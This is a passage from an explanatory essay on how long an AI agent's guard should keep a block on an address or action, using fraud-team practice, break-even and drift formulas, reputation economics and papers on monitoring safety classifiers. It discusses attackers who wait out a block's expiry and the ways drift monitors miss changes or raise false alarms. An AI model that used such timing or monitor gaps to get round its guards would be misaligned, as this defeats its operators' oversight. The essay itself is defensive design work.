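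Human review is probably the best general substitute for releasing blocked actions, because it can include severe actions without risking harm. Zamir's *How to measure false positives in fraud systems that hide them*, a guide for fraud teams, recommends having experienced investigators label a sample of blocked payments, and accepts that some cases will remain unclear. Reviewing 200 random blocks gives the same 6-point margin of error as releasing 200, but only if the reviewers are right. If 30% of blocks are false and reviewers misjudge 10% of cases in each direction, they will report 34%, and a larger sample won't correct this. The sample must also be random, so it can't be drawn only from appeals.

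Reviewers' time is limited too. In Deng's simulations, too few audits delayed the decision to automate, while too many eventually created more work than automation saved. The simulations used datasets with known answers, which real reviewers don't have.

Running a rule without enforcing it is much more informative for a stricter rule than for a relaxed one. Before a business adds a fraud rule, Stripe searches the business's past payments for matches and summarises how many led to disputes. This works for a new block because those payments went through and have outcomes. Payments stopped by an existing block have no such outcomes to help the business decide whether to remove it. Similarly, testing a relaxed rule for uploads might show that it would have allowed 300 more last month, but somebody would still have to find out whether they were harmless.

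Zamir considers later behaviour the most underrated source of evidence. If a customer whose payment was blocked returns with another card and makes a series of undisputed purchases, the block was probably a mistake. A coding agent's operator could similarly look for blocked commands that the user later ran by hand without causing problems. This method finds reliable examples of mistaken blocks but can't measure the overall error rate.

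Qu and colleagues used a model's scores in place of the missing outcomes for blocked payments. A language model wrote the rule for scoring these payments, which could use risk scores from both old and new fraud models. The resulting filter was more precise than one trained only on approved payments, by 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points depending on how much fraud it had to catch. But the rule relied mainly on the newest model's score. If that model wrongly rates a group of customers as risky, its score will support the old blocks on them, and only a release or some other outside evidence can reveal the mistake.

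## Working out how long a block should last

By releasing a random share of blocked payments, a company can learn how often its filter is wrong on average, but not when to delete a particular entry. Lifetimes in the cases so far range from a single turn in Claude Code to ten years for a US bankruptcy, and few come with a calculation to support them. A small model with invented numbers can show what a sensible lifetime depends on.

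### The break-even point

Suppose a guard has blocked a storage address and an agent tries to upload a file there. Let p be the chance that the upload is harmful, H the cost of a harm and c the cost of a false block. On average, allowing the upload costs p × H and refusing it costs (1 − p) × c. Refusing is cheaper as long as

p > c / (c + H)

If a harm is four times as bad as a false block, the guard should refuse an upload whenever p, the probability of harm, is above 20%. Most of the uploads it refuses when p is just above 20% will be harmless.

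In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a general version of this rule and points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. With Elkan's example figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Likewise, the same entry on a guard's list can justify refusing a request involving a customer database while allowing one involving a test log.

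### Adding drift

As the flag ages, it says less about the address. A simple way to describe this is

p(t) = b + (p0 − b) × e^(−λt)

Here p0 is the chance of harm when the guard stored the block, b is the base rate (the chance for a similar address that nobody has flagged), and λ is the speed of drift. Let p0 be 0.9, b 0.01 and λ 0.1 a month, so that the gap between p and the base rate halves about every seven months. The block should end when p reaches the break-even point, which happens after

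T = (1/λ) × ln((p0 − b) / (c/(c + H) − b))

| Cost of a harm | Refuse while p is above | Block should end after |
|---|---|---|
| H = c | 50% | 6 months |
| H = 4c | 20% | 15 months |
| H = 20c | 4.8% | 32 months |
| H = 50c | 2.0% | 45 months |
| H = 1,000c | 0.1% | Never |

In the last row, p never falls below the break-even point because the base rate of 1% is above it. The guard should therefore refuse uploads even to addresses that nobody has flagged, so the stored block adds nothing. This refusal should be a fixed rule for the whole type of action, like the hard denies in Claude Code. With these numbers, a fixed rule is appropriate whenever a harm is at least 99 times as bad as a false block.

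A fixed rule of this kind needs standing exemptions, and drift also limits how long they can last. If somebody verifies that an address is safe, p starts at zero and rises towards 1%. At H = 1,000c, p passes the break-even point after about one month, so the exemption would need a new check every month.

The lifetimes depend heavily on the inputs. If λ is half as large, every block should last twice as long. Setting p0 to 0.9 also assumes the flag is reliable. In the earlier example, where about five in six remembered blocks were mistakes, p0 would be about 0.17. At H = 4c the guard shouldn't store such a block, and at H = 20c it should keep it for about 14 months instead of 32.

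An operator can estimate λ by re-checking a sample of entries of different ages. If 90% of new entries and 50% of six-month-old ones turn out to be harmful, λ is about 0.1 a month. Credit records must drift much more slowly, since Musto found that a bankruptcy still helped to predict default after ten years, whereas at 0.1 a month a record that old would be useless for prediction.

### When a review is possible at a price

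Suppose a reviewer who is always right can check an upload at half the cost of a false block. Review is then the cheapest choice whenever both refusing and allowing would cost more than that on average:

| Cost of a harm | Refuse outright | Review each upload | Allow without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 4c | First 6 months | 6 to 20 months | After 20 months |
| H = 20c | First 6 months | 6 to 41 months | After 41 months |
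| H = 1,000c | First 6 months | From 6 months on | Never |

Real reviewers make mistakes, which matters most for severe harms. In the last row, once p has fallen to the base rate of 1%, an upload cleared by a reviewer who is right 90% of the time still has a 0.11% chance of being harmful. This is just above the 0.10% limit, so the guard should refuse the upload whatever the reviewer says, and the review is a waste of money. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would lower the chance to 0.05%, but the review would still be worth only about 0.44c.

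*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that rely on stored facts. As the potential harm from a mistake grows, the best choice can move from acting, to checking first, to declining without a check. An agent might send routine documents to an address it stored 60 days ago but confirm the address before shipping something valuable. In tests with simulated tools, a gate built on this principle spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action.

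Reviewing the entry itself can be worth much more than reviewing one upload, because the answer also applies to later uploads. At the break-even point with H = 4c, a perfect review saves up to 0.8c per upload. If the operator expects ten more uploads before circumstances change, the review is worth up to 8c. Reviewers should therefore start with entries that match many uploads and are close to break-even.

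### When a fresh match brings new evidence

Another refusal of the same address isn't new evidence, so the guard needs a fresh judgment that doesn't rely on the entry. It can then update the odds of harm, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if harmful) / (chance of this result if harmless)

Suppose a second guard has the error rates Anthropic published for Claude Code, catching 83% of dangerous actions and blocking 0.4% of harmless ones. If it flags an upload after 15 months, when p is 20%, p rises to 98% and the block should continue for about another 16 months. If it clears an upload, the odds fall to about a sixth of what they were. One cleared upload would then justify ending the block after about 4 months instead of 15 at H = 4c, and after 14 months instead of 32 at H = 20c. But if the second guard tends to make the same mistakes as the first, its result should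 count for much less.

An operator who tracks a block's record also has to decide how much each result counts. *Many Steps into One* found that counters giving successes and failures equal weight were slow to retire outdated shortcuts. If a shortcut's accuracy drops from 95% to 75%, the best weighting counts each failure about as much as seven successes. With that weighting, a counter could detect the change in 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than with equal weights, at the same rate of false alarms. In one test, weighting failures more heavily left 2% of outdated memories in use, compared with about half under equal weights.

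For a guard, one confirmed false block should similarly outweigh several confirmed correct ones. This weighting works only for entries with enough verified results. *Many Steps into One* shows that rarely used memories tend to go out of date before anyone can collect enough evidence to trust them. A block on an address that gets three uploads a year has the same problem, so it needs an end date or a review.

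### Waiting out a block

The drift equation assumes that a blocked address becomes safer with time whoever controls it, but a patient attacker can keep the address and try again when the block expires. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust Management for Defending On-Off Attacks*, describe this dilemma for computer networks. A system has to let members regain trust because some errors are accidental, but attackers can disguise deliberate attacks as accidents and regain trust the same way.

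If 10% of blocked addresses belong to attackers who will wait as long as necessary, p cannot fall below 10%. At H = 4c the block should then last about 22 months instead of 15. At H = 20c it should never expire just because time has passed, because 10% is above the limit of 4.8%.

Longer blocks for repeat offenders help somewhat. An attacker who strikes as soon as each 15-month block ends could attack eight times in ten years, but only four times if the block doubles in length after each attack. This assumes the attacker keeps the same address. If a new address costs a few dollars, few attackers will bother to wait, and a long block mostly affects whoever gets the old address next.

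Lifting the block in stages is probably a better defence. The model already gives each type of action its own end date, so the guard could allow small test logs after 15 months and more sensitive files after 32, while customer records stay blocked. An attacker who waits would gain little at first. Harmless uploads in the early stages shouldn't shorten the wait for later ones, because an attacker can easily send a few test logs to build up a good record.

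### Four ways to end a block

A block can end on a fixed date, after a period of disuse, through gradual loss of weight, or at renewal if no reviewer confirms it. The table applies each scheme to two addresses at H = 4c. One is now harmless and in daily use, while the other is still dangerous but nobody has tried to use it since it was flagged.

| Scheme | Harmless address in daily use | Dangerous address nobody uses |
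|---|---|---|
| Ends after 15 months | Blocked for 15 months | Released after 15 months |
| Ends after 6 months without a match | Blocked indefinitely | Released after 6 months |
| Weight halves every 30 days | Released after about 2 months | Released after about 2 months |
| Needs a review every 6 months to continue | Released at the first good review | Stays blocked if reviewers have the facts |

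A **fixed date** is the simplest choice. If the drift equation is right, it is also the best choice when there is no new evidence. Its weakness is that λ is only an estimate. If the true rate is 0.05 a month, p is still about 42% when a 15-month block ends.

**Expiry after disuse** suits ordinary memories better than blocks. An agent that hasn't needed a fact for months can probably do without it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a memory lose relevance the longer it goes without a successful retrieval, until the system deletes or archives it. But if a legitimate address is blocked, people keep trying to use it, and under this rule each refusal would renew the block. A better rule would renew a block only when a fresh check confirms that a match is harmful. Even then, simple rules for deleting memories can discard important information that agents seldom need,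 as *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns.

**Gradual loss of weight** gives the same result as a fixed date if the guard only compares p with a limit. It helps when the guard combines the old flag with other evidence, since a faded flag can still decide a doubtful case. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running long-lived agents, halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days. It calculates the reduction when it reads the fact and keeps the original value, so an operator can change the rate later. However, the confidence falls towards zero instead of towards a base rate. Confidence in a block that starts at 90% would fall below the limit for H = 1,000c after about ten months, although the guard should still refuse.

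Of the four options, only **renewal after review** can distinguish between the two addresses. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a related scheme for agents' memories. A new memory is provisional until at least two evaluations show that it helps and none shows harm. After three harmful results in a row, the system stops using an active memory but keeps its history, and a later evaluation can restore it. The drawback is that reviews take work, and if reviewers fall behind, all the blocks lapse together, including the most important ones. An operator could let minor blocks lapse by default and keep severe ones in force until someone reviews them.

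### What economists say about the length of records

*Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) studies a similar question for markets where buyers rely on sellers' records. It assumes that each seller is either good or bad and can change at random times. A buyer learns the quality only after paying, then leaves a positive or negative record. Without new records, the chance that a seller is good drifts towards the market average, exactly as p drifts towards the base rate above. The paper's formula for how long to keep a negative record is the lifetime formula above with p0 = 1 and a different limit.

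If the average seller isn't worth buying from, permanent records eventually destroy the market. Every good seller turns bad at some point and gets a negative record. As the record ages, buyers come to see the seller as average at best, so the seller never trades again. A guard could permanently exclude storage addresses in the same way if it blocked every address with a past incident and couldn't detect when one had changed.

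The model's remedy is to delete negative records after a while. Buyers then can't tell a seller whose record was deleted from one who never had one, and they buy from both because the group as a whole is good enough. Some of these purchases lose money, but the purchases show which sellers have improved. Individual buyers ignore this benefit because it goes to later buyers, so the best policy deletes records before the break-even point.

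The difference can be large. Suppose 80% of sellers are good, a good product is worth twice its cost and a bad one is worth nothing, each seller has one chance a month to sell, and λ is again 0.1. A seller with a negative record becomes worth buying from after about 10 months, but Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formula puts the best deletion date at about 4 months. Deleting the record at 4 months instead of 10 raises the market's average surplus per chance to sell only from 0.70 to 0.73 times the product's cost. With no records at all, the surplus is 0.60 times the cost.

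Releasing a block early helps a guard only if someone finds out what happened afterwards. Early release, like random release, therefore suits blocks on low-stakes, reversible actions whose results are easy to check.

#### Why good and bad records need different lifetimes

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo conclude that in a market with poor average quality, the intermediary should wait long enough before deleting negative records but delete positive ones early. A negative record keeps a bad seller out of the group without records, which makes buyers more willing to try that group. A positive record takes a good seller out of the group, which makes the rest look worse. Sellers with good records also sell more, so they tend to collect new ones.

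Lists of trusted addresses can have this effect on a guard. If 10 of 1,000 addresses are dangerous, the risk from an unknown one is 1%. Putting 900 of the safe ones on a trusted list leaves 10 dangerous addresses among the other 100, so the risk from an unlisted address rises to 10%. At H = 20c the guard should then refuse every unlisted address, so a legitimate new one can't build up a record. Unlike the buyers in the model, a guard can review new addresses or try them with a harmless upload, so the operator doesn't have to shorten the trusted list. Exemptions still need to expire, because a safe address can become dangerous.

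Other models give different advice because they emphasise incentives. Elul and Gottardi (2015), in *Bankruptcy*, study borrowers who can influence whether their projects succeed. An earlier version of *Bankruptcy* explains that forgetting defaults weakens borrowers' incentive to avoid a first default, but can give those who have already defaulted a reason to protect their restored reputation. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo say that Elul and Gottardi favour forgetting defaults and keeping records of successful repayments forever, and that this would make trade collapse in a market with poor average quality. Kaya and Roy (2020), in *Market Screening with Limited Records*, find that longer records don't always increase the gains from trade, because they give bad sellers more reason to imitate good ones.

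The right model for a guard depends on what it has blocked. For a storage address, the main concerns are drift and learning, because an address can't respond to incentives. A person with a banned account may well respond to them, and a ban deters less when everyone knows it will end soon.

### Detecting drift as it happens

The model assumes that drift is steady, but a new supplier contract can make a block wrong overnight. An operator could instead watch for signs that the guard's decisions are getting worse. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built such a monitor for safety classifiers, which label chatbot exchanges as safe or unsafe. The monitor uses the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. It treats "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately, because errors in the first miss harm and errors in the second block something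 harmless. An unusual rise in likely errors of either kind sets off an alarm, and nobody has to label new cases first.

Sandoval and Topcu gradually added new categories of harmful content to the traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically once the new material reached 11.5% of traffic. In 20 further runs they added harmless content that the classifier wrongly blocked, and the monitor detected that too, at about 5.7% of traffic. It raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs in which the traffic did not change. After an alarm, a language model labelled up to 1,500 examples to update the monitor's error estimates, which restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases.

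The drift in these tests was artificial, and the method requires access to the classifier's internals. Repeated updates can also make the monitor less sensitive, because it treats each new mix of traffic as normal. In two of five tests with a series of changes, it eventually missed one.

Simpler monitors track only the classifier's scores. Leong (2026) tested one in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. It detected 86.8% of artificial changes, but false alarms became 5.4 times as common under mixed traffic unless Leong recalibrated it. A change in scores also doesn't prove that decisions have become worse, as *DriftGuard* (2026) points out about drift monitors in general. For example, if a company starts a new project, its agents may use many new addresses while the guard remains just as accurate.

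None of these monitors can replace end dates for individual blocks, because an address with three uploads a month accounts for far too little traffic to set off an alarm. But an alarm about false blocks is a good reason to review recent entries of the same type earlier than scheduled.

### When cases aren't independent

The break-even rule treats each upload as a separate decision and assumes that the harm from each kind of error is known. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025), a single fixed limit suits such decisions. If reviewers have time for only 20 cases a day, the operator has to rank the cases instead of applying a fixed limit.

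The harm from a release or a false block can also depend on what happened before. If releasing a thief's address lets them upload ten files before anyone notices, the release risks ten harms instead of one. That raises H from 4c to 40c and the block's lifetime from 15 months to 41. A user's fifth false block in a week may do more harm than the first, because it may persuade them to turn the guard off.

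Blocks often become outdated together. When a company signs a contract with a storage provider, for example, every block on that provider's addresses may become wrong on the same day. A reviewer who finds one outdated block should therefore check the related ones instead of waiting for them to expire.

If a guard blocks 1,000 addresses during one attack and gives them all the same expiry date, the attacker can use every address they still control again as soon as that date arrives. The operator could first release 20 at random and watch them for harmful activity. If even two or three are harmful, the rest are probably still too risky to release when H = 20c.
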